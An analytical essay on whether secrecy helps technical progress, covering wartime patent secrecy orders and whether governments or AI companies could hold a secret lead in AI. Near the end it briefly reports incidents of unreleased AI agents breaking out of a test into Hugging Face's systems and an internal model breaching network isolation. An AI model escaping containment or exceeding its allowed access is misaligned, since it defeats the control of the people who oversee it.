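Kantrowitz explained why errors survive by distinguishing ordinary errors from "cherished" ones. People can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone important. A cherished error is one that powerful people want to keep for prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, he wrote, the dispute becomes a political battle that the stronger side wins, although both sides may talk as if the question were technical.

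Kantrowitz thought secrecy would do the most damage to projects that attempt a large advance, because they make more mistakes and need more new ideas. A project that makes a small improvement can mostly follow a plan.

Kantrowitz also thought the damage from secrecy would grow as people saw colleagues use it to hide failures or win promotion without being punished, and started to do the same. Because this behavior takes time to spread, a new organization set up in an emergency can benefit from secrecy before the bad habits take hold. He was convinced that the United States would have done much worse in the Second World War if it had entered the war with an old and well-developed system of secrecy.

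Los Alamos fits his description of a new organization. The historian George Dyson, in *Secrecy versus Openness*, dates the laboratory's first formal secrecy policies to 15 November 1943, months after it opened. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, promised to keep the burden of these policies as small as possible. By 1981 the physicist Edward Teller, who had worked there, complained that the country had millions of classified technical documents and that the secrecy hurt Americans more than it could help anyone else.

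Kantrowitz found support in Admiral Inman's objections to open research in cryptography. The NSA had warned that a few mathematicians with no access to its secrets might show other countries that their codes were insecure, or invent codes that even the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz inferred that the NSA expected a small open effort to find things that other countries' best secret efforts would miss, and he asked why American secret efforts should be any different.

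The question is fair, but Inman could have answered that many of the countries he worried about had small codebreaking services, which could easily miss something that a few good academics would find. The NSA had far more mathematicians. The known discoveries support both men. IBM's secret team was far ahead on differential cryptanalysis but seems to have missed linear cryptanalysis, which an outsider found.

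Kantrowitz wanted the government to pay for open research programs alongside the secret ones and keep them separate. He told Reason, in *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, that open work on missile defense would outpace the classified work, and that open cryptography would warn Americans that an enemy might be able to break their codes. In both world wars, the Germans kept trusting codes that the British were reading. This is his best example, because it clearly shows a secret organization failing to find a serious error. But he admitted, "I'd like to know the history of secrecy better". He gives few cases in his essay and does not try to count them.

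### Secret organizations that kept working

Gregory Lewis, replying to Kantrowitz's argument in an online discussion, accepted that secrecy has drawbacks but doubted that they keep growing. The NSA, DARPA and many defense contractors have done secret technical work for decades, and Lewis saw no obvious sign that they were much worse at it in the 1980s than in the 1950s. He conceded that bigger budgets might have hidden a decline, but thought that anyone who claims secrecy gradually damages an organization should have to show it.

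An agency may reasonably accept the drawbacks of secrecy indefinitely if they stay about the same from year to year, but if they grow, it should keep secrets only in emergencies.

The development of stealth aircraft supports Lewis's view. The Skunk Works had been building secret aircraft for more than thirty years when Lockheed's managers overruled its veterans and put radar specialists in charge. The veterans' faith in aerodynamics was the kind of belief Kantrowitz expected senior people to protect. The managers had a strong reason to choose correctly, because the Pentagon was going to test Lockheed's model against Northrop's at a radar range. Evidently, a secret project can correct an error its senior people are attached to if it has a rival and a test whose result neither side can dispute.

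Other cases support Kantrowitz's view. Blaze, an outsider, found a flaw that let users defeat the NSA's Clipper system. GCHQ left its own public-key methods unused, though cost was at least as much to blame as secrecy.

In *Balancing National Security Concerns with Scientific Openness* (1999), Michael May, a former director of one of the two American nuclear weapons laboratories, argued that the United States had the most open defense research in the world and also the best. The Soviet Union had put barriers between laboratories, between ministries, and between scientists with and without clearances. As a result, he said, it failed to use its best ideas, and in many cases the Americans used them instead. Ufimtsev's theory of diffraction is one example. But May acknowledged that heavy American spending was a principal reason for the lead. The two countries also differed in wealth, industry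 and political system, so comparing them cannot show how much openness contributed.

Private companies are a further difficulty for Kantrowitz, because they routinely develop products in secret and many do it very well. He seems to have anticipated this, since he worries in his essay about operations that face neither public scrutiny nor a free market. A company's mistakes come out when customers try the product or buy a competitor's instead. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that an organization can do without open criticism if something else exposes its errors. It also works only for companies that sell what they develop. A company that kept its best technology for internal use would lose much of this check on its mistakes.

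### What secrecy orders did to invention

Better evidence comes from patents. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies an American program that ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret during the Second World War. The orders covered about 4% of all applications, but 38% of those in radar and 45% of those in cryptography. Inventors had no right of appeal and risked two years in prison if they disobeyed. On 30 November 1945, the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders. The study excludes the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret.

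He measured later invention by checking whether later patents cited an earlier one as related work. Comparing secret patents directly with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as others of the same type and year.

Gross instead relied on the orders all ending together, which meant that an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from early 1945 stayed secret for less than a year. For each filing year, he compared secret patents with others in the same technical class, and he accounted separately for applications that officials had reviewed and decided not to restrict. If secrecy discourages later invention, secret patents from 1940 should do worse in this comparison than those from 1945.

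The table shows how much more or less likely secret patents were to receive at least one citation than patents that officials had reviewed and cleared. It separates applicants who worked for the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the main wartime research agency, from those who did not.

| Applicants | Filed in 1940 | Filed in 1945 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without OSRD contracts | 6.5 points lower | 6.4 points higher | 12.9 points |
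| With OSRD contracts | 4.8 points higher | 3.2 points higher | −1.6 points |
| All | No difference | 3.0 points higher | 3.0 points |

Only the change of 12.9 points is statistically significant. Since 86% of the patents in that group received a citation, this is an increase of nearly 15%. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, gives the 15% figure for secret patents in general and adds that the effect was weaker for contractors. The 2022 version shows no detectable effect for contractors or for the full sample. Contractors may differ because they could get permission to share a secret invention with others working on the war.

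The loss seems to have been temporary. Patents that had stayed secret for longer received fewer citations from inventions filed three or four years after them, but the difference faded among inventions filed later. Inventors eventually returned to the subject, but a few years of follow-up work never happened. The study probably underestimates the loss, because American patents did not list citations until 1947.

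Firms were also less likely to patent in a field again if officials had made a larger share of their wartime applications in that field secret, and this was still true in the late 1950s. The effect was strongest for small firms and those without OSRD contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks it more likely that they did less research, because a switch to trade secrets should have shown up most in large firms.

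The secrecy orders largely kept the inventions out of sight. Gross listed 1,143 new technical terms from the titles of wartime patents and traced them through other patents and a large collection of books. Terms from secret patents did not become more common until 1945, when their use jumped. Outsiders may still have found some of the same things under other names.

War is an unusual time for invention, so a study of peacetime secrecy orders is a useful check. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) examines American patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that officials made secret and later released. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the economists counted how many new inventions cited the older patents that each secret one had built on. They matched 1,313 of these older patents with 3,176 others that had led to a public patent instead. The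 two groups came from the same technical classes and years and had received the same number of citations before the secrecy order.

While an order was in force, the lines of work that ran into a secret patent produced about 40% fewer new inventions than the others, and they still lagged after it ended. Companies outside the defense industry showed a similar drop, so changes in how defense firms patent cannot explain all of it. The groups were matched on recorded characteristics, but officials chose which inventions to restrict, and they may have chosen lines of work that differed in ways the records do not show.

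The two studies are good evidence that hiding an invention slows other people's work on related ones. Neither tests Kantrowitz's claim that secrecy gradually weakens the organization that imposes it. Testing that would require following comparable secret and open organizations for decades, and the secret ones would have to reveal their failures.

The slowdown may lengthen a secret holder's lead. Under the simple model of rediscovery, if hiding one result makes outsiders 40% less likely to reach the next one in any given year, the expected gap on the next result grows from ten years to almost seventeen. This is only an illustration, because the patent studies do not measure rediscovery directly. But outsiders who do less work in the field also publish less that the secret holder can use.

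## Whether a government could hold a secret lead in AI

To build a better AI model than any company has, an intelligence agency would need enormous numbers of chips and the data centers and electricity to run them. Four technology companies will each spend more on this infrastructure in 2026 than the United States spends on all its intelligence agencies. An agency can more easily gain an advantage by using a company's model, especially if it gets the model early or with fewer restrictions. Reporting from 2026 describes the NSA using companies' models and does not mention the agency having a better one.

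### What NSA officials have said

Gilbert Herrera became the NSA's director of research in 2021, so he would probably have known if the agency had built an advanced language model by then. But in a May 2023 interview with The Record, *The NSA’s research chief on emerging tech*, he said AI was developing "much faster than I ever expected". He had not thought it could help with scientific research and was only beginning to change his mind. He said part of his directorate's job was to watch research in universities and industry so that new technology did not take the agency by surprise.

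About eighteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Herrera told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that ChatGPT had been "a fundamental change in AI". He also said that large language models cost a lot to make but very little to use. An agency that accepts this has a good reason to use someone else's model rather than build its own.

Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, told The Cipher Brief that "Government always lags behind industry in technological innovation" in answer to a question about how quickly the US government was adopting AI. GCHQ's early work on public-key cryptography shows that this is not always true.

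These statements are weak evidence by themselves, because officials protect secrets. When Diffie asked Ellis in 1982 how he had invented public-key cryptography, Ellis, by his own account, gave an evasive answer. An NSA official with a secret model might also claim to be surprised by ChatGPT. The stronger reason to believe Herrera is that building such a model takes money and equipment that an agency would struggle to hide.

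### Why a model is harder to hide than a cipher attack

Cocks worked out his encryption scheme in half an hour without any equipment. AI research has needed many more resources, as Herrera's short history of the field in his interview with The Record shows. He counted three periods when enthusiasm for AI collapsed because researchers lacked computing power, data or infrastructure. He thinks the field finally succeeded when it had enough data and computing power, along with new technology such as the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip now widely used to train AI models.

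The NSA collects so much data that finding everything of value can be nearly impossible, according to an MIT Technology Review article that Schneier quotes in *Interview with the Head of the NSA's Research Directorate*. The article also mentions legal and ethical problems. Intercepted messages could teach a model a lot about the agency's targets, but there is no obvious reason they would make the model better at mathematics or programming than a company's model.

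Money is a bigger obstacle. The United States pays for most of its intelligence work through two programs. The National Intelligence Program covers the entire CIA and the NSA's strategic intelligence work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations. The table compares the two programs' funding for the 2026 fiscal year with what four companies expect to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. The government figures come from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* and *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*, and the company figures come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

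| Spender | 2026, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| National Intelligence Program | 78.1 |
| Military Intelligence Program | 30.9 |
| Both intelligence programs | 109.0 |
| Meta | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 170 |
| Google | 195–205 |
| Amazon | 220 |
| All four companies | 720–740 |

The two intelligence programs together receive about 15% of what the four companies plan to spend in a year, or less than two months of the companies' spending at about $2 billion a day. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, says most of the third-quarter spending went on chips and server sites. Even these companies are finding this spending hard to afford. In that quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in.

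This comparison exaggerates the companies' advantage, because they build data centers mainly to serve customers. A government that wanted one excellent model for its own staff could do without most of that capacity. But even if training and research took only a tenth of the four companies' spending, that would be about $73 billion, or two-thirds of the combined budget of the two intelligence programs, which also have to pay for staff, satellites and everything else the agencies do.

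The government could look for money outside the National and Military Intelligence Programs. UA.News' *Pentagon announces $30.9bn US military intelligence budget* notes that the two programs leave out some intelligence spending, such as certain drone programs, and the rest of the defense budget is much larger. Officials also publish only the total for each program. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives a request of $81.9 billion for fiscal year 2027. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives a request of $50.0 billion, $19.1 billion more than the military program received in 2026, and the details are classified.

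Even if Congress approved that entire increase and the Pentagon spent every dollar of it on a secret AI project, the four companies would spend as much in ten days. SpaceX alone plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on expanding its Colossus data centers in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua. That is about twice the total intelligence request for that year.

The Manhattan Project hid the purpose of huge factories, so a government might disguise a large data center by calling it a weather-forecasting center or by renting space from a cloud company. Hiding the chip purchases would be harder, because few companies can make the most advanced chips and those companies have to account for their sales to shareholders. A small secret computing center is quite plausible, but one that rivals those of AI companies would leave evidence in several places.

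These figures apply only to the United States. China does not publish its intelligence budget, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison there. A secret Chinese project would still need chips and power, although the government might be able to take them from Chinese companies.

### Whether a secret method could make up for less money

An agency might overcome its shortage of money by discovering a much cheaper way to train models. A few good mathematicians could make such a discovery, and it might fit on a few pages, as Cocks's scheme did. For example, if a company trained its best model on $20 billion worth of equipment, an agency with a method that needed a tenth of the computing power could match that model with $2 billion worth, which it might be able to afford and hide.

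This is the most plausible way for an agency to repeat the pattern in AI, but the agency would face two difficulties that GCHQ did not. Ellis could prove on paper that his idea was possible, while AI researchers usually have to train models to find out whether a method works. A method that helps a small model may also fail on a large one, so the agency would need a lot of computing equipment just to test its ideas.

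A government would also have to compete with AI companies. Few people outside the agencies were working on ciphers in the early 1970s, but AI companies employ many researchers to look for cheaper training methods, and any company that finds one can save billions of dollars. Companies would therefore probably match an agency's discovery before long. Once a company had the same method, it could run it on far more equipment, and the agency would fall behind again.

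### Agencies as users of company models

The NSA already uses some models that the public cannot. Anthropic initially restricted its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organizations because it was so good at hacking. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* cites an Axios report that the NSA was using the model even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, was trying to block Anthropic as a supplier. Axios also reported that British intelligence services had access through the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

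Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks. The agency was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." He did not say whether any company had given the agency a model before release. His remark does not rule out that the NSA already has a better model of its own. Such a model would reduce the agency's need for the companies' models, but the NSA would still want access to them because it helps decide which ones need government testing.

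An executive order from June 2026 set up that testing. Companies can voluntarily give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government's lead over the public could be longer, since the public may get the model after those partners do. Defense One could not establish that the program was fully working in August. However, Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that by the end of September, Google was voluntarily giving the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it was withholding from the general public.

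Some officials had seen unreleased models before then. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the center has run more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that companies give it versions with weaker safeguards.

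Weaker safeguards can matter as much as early access. Google designed Argon to refuse requests that could help with a cyberattack. An agency with a version that did not refuse them could do things ordinary customers could not, even if that version were no more intelligent. But the testing agreements do not show that spies can use such versions in their daily work.

Agencies can also connect a company's model to secret documents. Fortune (2026) describes firms that do this with retrieval-augmented generation. If an analyst asks about a foreign radar, the software searches a classified archive for relevant reports and passes them to the model with the question. The model can then give an answer that nobody outside the agency could get from it. But the reports don't help it prove a theorem, so on that task it does no better than anyone else's copy.

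An agency could go further and train a small model for one job, such as interpreting unfamiliar radio signals, where Blaze suspected the NSA had a large advantage. A model for that job might need little computing power by industry standards, and the recordings needed to train it might exist only inside the agency. The NSA could be years ahead on such a task without anyone outside knowing. Kosiba said the agency has used AI in various forms for decades, which would have given it time to build such tools, but he did not describe any.

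These arrangements don't put a government ahead of the company that trained the general-purpose model it uses, and they leave it dependent on that company and on political decisions. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported that parts of the NSA lost access to a newer Anthropic model in June. Defense One attributes this to a dispute over export controls between Anthropic and the administration, which later lifted the restrictions. Federal customers can even get a model later than the public. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public in July, but they reached the company's approved service for federal agencies only in August.

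A government can also gain a lead by limiting who else may use a company's model. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In September, Britain's AI Security Institute cited Anthropic as saying that no organization outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, later said he was confident that British testers would get the latest models, but acknowledged the risk of being "reliant on someone else's technology".

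This kind of lead resembles the one that patent secrecy orders create, because the government restricts a private invention. Restricting a company's model would cost the government far less than building a rival one. But the company's staff would know about the model, and the lead would last only until another developer matched it. Defense One notes that within months of the first Mythos model, OpenAI and others introduced models with similar abilities.

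### What would reveal a secret state project

Some signs would appear while a government was still building its model. Intelligence or defense spending might rise by tens of billions of dollars a year without a convincing explanation. Chip makers might report large sales that analysts could not match to any known buyer. Satellite photographs might show a large government data center with its own power supply. Each sign could have another cause, since governments also buy computers to simulate nuclear weapons and store intercepted data. Two or three together would be much harder to explain without a secret AI project.

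The movement of researchers might be easier to notice. Flerov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because its leading fission researchers had stopped publishing. That clue would be less useful now if AI companies already keep much of their research private. But if dozens of well-known researchers left those companies for unnamed government jobs, their former colleagues would probably talk about it.

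These signs would show only that a government was trying to catch up. To show that it had overtaken the companies, someone would have to compare its model with theirs on the same tasks, or leak the results of such a comparison. A string of cyberattacks that used flaws no company's model could find would be weaker evidence, because skilled people find such flaws too, and the attackers might have used a company model with its safeguards removed.

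How agencies treat AI companies could also help show whether the government has a secret lead. If the NSA had a much better model of its own, it might lose interest in using the companies' models, except to test them for danger. In 2026, it was still asking for access to all of them.

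## Whether AI companies could hold a lead of years

AI companies have the chips and researchers that an intelligence agency would struggle to assemble, and they use their newest models before anyone else can. Estimates from 2026 put this head start at two to three months. To extend it to years, a company would have to keep its best models to itself, stop its methods from leaking, and improve faster than rivals that are also trying to pull ahead.

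### How far ahead the internal models are

Developers keep every major model unreleased for some time while they test it, train it to refuse harmful requests and make it cheaper to run. Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney said in their 2025 AI Frontiers commentary on hidden models that this period lasted months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) puts it at weeks to months. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

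The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* says that in early 2026 the top companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, does not explain how it measured the gap. It wants companies to disclose such models to the government, so it has no obvious reason to understate their lead.

Buck, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, arrived at a similar number in *How useful is the information you get*. He asked how far into the future he would have to see to learn as much as he would by joining a leading AI company, and estimated two and a half months. The company staff he asked typically gave similar answers. His estimate covers safety methods and company plans as well as what the models can do. On capabilities alone, he thinks staff now learn little before outsiders,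 because competition makes companies release their models quickly.

Some past gaps were longer. Buck notes that OpenAI had its first reasoning model, o1, for at least ten months before releasing it in September 2024. OpenAI announced the next one, o3, in December 2024 but took four months to release it, so people outside the company knew what o3 could do before they could use it. In 2026, Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview a month after its staff began using the model, so the concealment lasted one month, although most people still had no access.

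The newest reports describe a large gap between public and unreleased models but do not give its length in months or years. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources. They told her in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted the companies could release them safely. The two-month estimate may therefore be out of date. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially difficult to assess.

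### What a lead of months is worth

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, but noted that from 2024 it might have been doubling every three to five months. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a lead of *t* months multiplies it by 2 to the power *t*/*d*.

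| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | 512 times |

Suppose the best public model can do tasks that take a person ten hours. At the faster pace, a model two months ahead could do 14-hour tasks, and one three years ahead could do 5,120-hour tasks, which would take a person about two and a half years of full-time work.

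The three-year figures assume that one rate of progress will continue for years, and METR based its first estimate of the faster rate on only six models. The forum post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been spending a rapidly growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that share cannot keep growing at the same rate. The formula also gives absurd results over long periods. A sixteen-year lead, as long as IBM's on differential cryptanalysis, would multiply task length by about 280 trillion.

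Past models show how large a three-year lead would be. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026. A company with a three-year lead when GPT-4 came out would already have had something close to GPT-5.5. It is very hard to believe that OpenAI had such a model, because it spent the next three years releasing weaker ones and repeatedly lost first place to Google.

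A two-month lead would barely show up on the same index. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is a little over 2 points in two months, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

Even so, a short lead in AI can matter more than a long one in cryptography. IBM's sixteen-year lead concerned one way of attacking ciphers, and GCHQ had a six-year lead on an idea it never used. An AI company can use a new model as soon as training ends and run many copies on different problems. Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature scheme took about 60 hours to find, develop and check. A company with a two-month lead would have time for two dozen projects of that length in a row, and many more if it ran them in parallel.

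### How close the rivals are

Several large AI companies are trying to build the same thing with similar methods, so each is likely to find what another has found. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the top four companies within 25 points of each other on a chess-style rating scale based on people's votes between models. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the votes. The scale may make the companies look closer than they are, since voters may not notice which model is better at very hard problems.

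First place also changed often, passing between OpenAI and Google at least six times from March 2025 to March 2026 by Epoch AI's scores. Google took the lead with new Gemini models in March 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, and OpenAI took it back after 16, 23 and 14 days. Most of these changes were smaller than the margin of error, so the order at any one time is uncertain. The scores show much more clearly that neither company's released models were far ahead of the other's.

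First place changed often, more likely because the companies were developing similar models at about the same time than because one of them was hiding a much better one. A company could hide such a model and release just enough to keep up, but it would lose customers each time a rival took first place, and it would have to accept that loss for years.

Other developers are further behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. It also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This second lag shows how soon the wider public can match a company's released model.

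Epoch's method for calculating the four-month figure favors the open models. In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical samples. If Epoch required it to have the higher score, the lag would be six months. The average difference in score is 8 points, which takes the leading models almost seven months to gain at 14 points a year.

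*How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The longer figure is probably more accurate, because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Adding the institute's two-month estimate to the full range of four to ten months gives six to twelve months, which is roughly the time between a company's staff first having a capability and anyone being able to download a model that matches it.

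This estimate assumes the company releases its model. Buck thinks open-weight developers probably rely heavily on distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a better one. They could not distill a model they had no access to, so they might take longer to match it.

### Staff, announcements and accidents

A GCHQ mathematician in the 1970s could not take his knowledge to a competitor, but AI researchers can and do change employers. Buck says he often hears gossip about one AI company from friends at another. He estimates that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-informed outsider doesn't. One employee who left for a rival could therefore tell it a great deal, even without taking any documents.

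Companies also have reasons to announce their results, because unlike intelligence agencies they need customers and investors. Anthropic now has public shareholders. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have publicized what their unreleased models can do. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. OpenAI used an unreleased model to help produce solutions to many other mathematical problems.

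A company with no products to sell could keep its progress secret for longer. The America First Policy Institute points to Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever. The company has never released a model, and the institute says the US government cannot see what it is working on. But without income from customers, such a company has to persuade investors to pay for its chips.

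Accidents can reveal what a company has not announced. In 2026, AI agents broke out of a company's test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mills writes that unreleased models were responsible. The break-in showed that these models could get through a real organization's defenses, but not how they were trained, just as the F-117 crash in 1986 did not show how to build a stealth aircraft.

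OpenAI has since tried to make such accidents less likely. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation. OpenAI now requires its most advanced training environments to be cut off from the internet. If this works, outsiders will have fewer accidents to learn from.

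New laws may partly make up for that. California, New York and the European Union require leading developers to report on the risks of using models internally. According to Buck, California's law requires a report to a state office every three months. A company that wanted to hide a dangerous model for three years would have to keep it out of about twelve reports or persuade officials to stay quiet. Rivals would not necessarily learn anything from the reports.

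### Whether AI research can lengthen a lead

The best argument for a lead of years is that AI models can help build better AI models. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff produced eight times as much code per person as they had on average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. If a company's models made its research twice as fast as its rivals', its lead would grow by a year every year. A company that started two months ahead would then need almost three years to build a three-year lead, or less than four months if its research were ten times as fast as its rivals'.

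But rivals also have AI models. If a rival gets each new model, and the faster research that comes with it, exactly two months after the leader does, the lead stays at two months however fast both companies progress.

However, Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the same delay represents a larger difference in capability as progress speeds up. If time horizons doubled every month instead of every four, a two-month lead would be a 4-fold difference in task length instead of a 1.4-fold one. Time horizons would have to double about once a week for a two-month lead to match the 512-fold difference that a three-year lead would bring at the current pace.

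For the lead to grow in months as well, something has to slow the rivals down. The leader could do this by withholding its models, which would prevent other developers from using them for research or distilling them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants clearly said what they expected companies to do with a model that could do AI research. Half expected companies to keep it internal, and four expected a public release. One predicted that a company would keep its largest model internal and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

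Patel thinks companies will have increasing incentives to withhold their models. Releasing a model takes people away from research, because the company has to build safeguards and products around it and deal with legal questions. The company may also fear a public backlash if each release threatens more jobs. Its managers may expect to earn far more by being first to build an AI that surpasses people than by selling the model they have now.

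Buck agrees that a company with a solid lead would feel less pressure to release its models, but in 2026 he still saw competition pushing companies to release. Mills describes a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future top models internal, but the debate was about safety, and neither company had announced such a policy. Withholding models would most hurt rivals that depend on distillation, while Google can train its own models without OpenAI's.

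Regulation could limit this kind of lead. Patel reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a newly trained model to develop a better one. Patel would also require the model to have been publicly available for at least 90 days first. His version would prevent a company from doing its research with a model the public had never seen, although the company could still keep a model private for other work.

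### Whether the speed-up compounds

For AI research to produce a runaway lead, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner. Evidence from 2026 shows that AI is speeding up some of the work, but estimates of how much vary widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI made coding about twice as fast. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April, estimated their own average speed-up at 4 times.

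The employees' figure had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. AI Futures assumed a slower increase, with the gain above normal speed doubling every five months. Coding that is now twice as fast as normal would then be three times as fast in five months and five times as fast in ten. The forecast is based partly on people's impressions of their own work, which can be wrong.

Faster coding also does not speed up research by the same amount. If coding is half the work of a project and becomes four times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. AI Futures cites a private estimate of a 1.7-times speedup for AI research labor as a whole. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, and more code does not give them more chips to run those experiments on.

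If research were compounding strongly, the best models should be improving at an increasing rate. Epoch AI instead finds that they have improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. This is more than double the rate for models without reasoning, but it has not visibly increased since then. The lack of acceleration is some evidence against strong compounding so far. AI could still be having a smaller effect, because progress might have slowed without its help as the easier improvements ran out.

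METR has examined this question inside Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary of the review, a comparison that included other companies' models put Anthropic's speed-up at 1.4 times, which METR thought might be too low. METR saw no clear shortage of ideas, chips or data that would stop the acceleration within 12 months, and it called the risk of further acceleration significant. But its view of those limits changed several times during the review. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment about whether Anthropic is moving further ahead of its competitors.

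### Keeping the methods secret

A company that finds better methods has to keep them from its rivals. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains why this is harder than guarding a finished model. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are a large file that a company can keep on secure servers. But a training method may be simple enough to describe in conversation, and it also exists in code, documents and the memories of many employees.

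The study lists 44 ways an outsider could obtain such a method. The experts it consulted thought even the least capable spies could exploit human weaknesses, such as an employee who says too much at a conference. The study sets out five levels of protection. The two lowest mostly require good ordinary practice. The two highest include isolated and shielded workplaces, government-style background checks, and limits on where researchers can travel and whom they can talk to. Companies might need government help to reach those levels, and the restrictions would hinder research.

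A company that kept its methods secret could gain a large advantage. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods were three years ahead of a rival's could match the rival's model with about one twenty-third of the computing power. A secret tenfold reduction in the computing power needed would equal a lead of about 27 months.

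But even if security prevents rivals from stealing a method, they may discover it themselves. Buck gives the example of the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew of them before Google's DeepMind published them. Three companies had evidently reached similar results, as Merton would have expected.

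OpenAI's reasoning models are a better example of a secret that was kept. By November 2023 at the latest, the company had used reinforcement learning to train a model to work through problems step by step. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies also knew about the method. It released o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, the following January. OpenAI's lead over developers of open-weight models was therefore about 14 months, but only four of those months came after it had shown publicly that the approach worked.

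Buck doubts that companies have many other secrets this important, because open-weight developers stay fairly close to them despite having less computing power and worse data. He concedes that distillation makes those developers look closer than they would be if they relied on their own methods.

### What state secrecy could add

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for government protection in Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series. He expected American companies to be years ahead of China if they could keep their methods secret, with an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. But he thought their security was so poor that they were giving this advantage away. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and some talked about them at parties.

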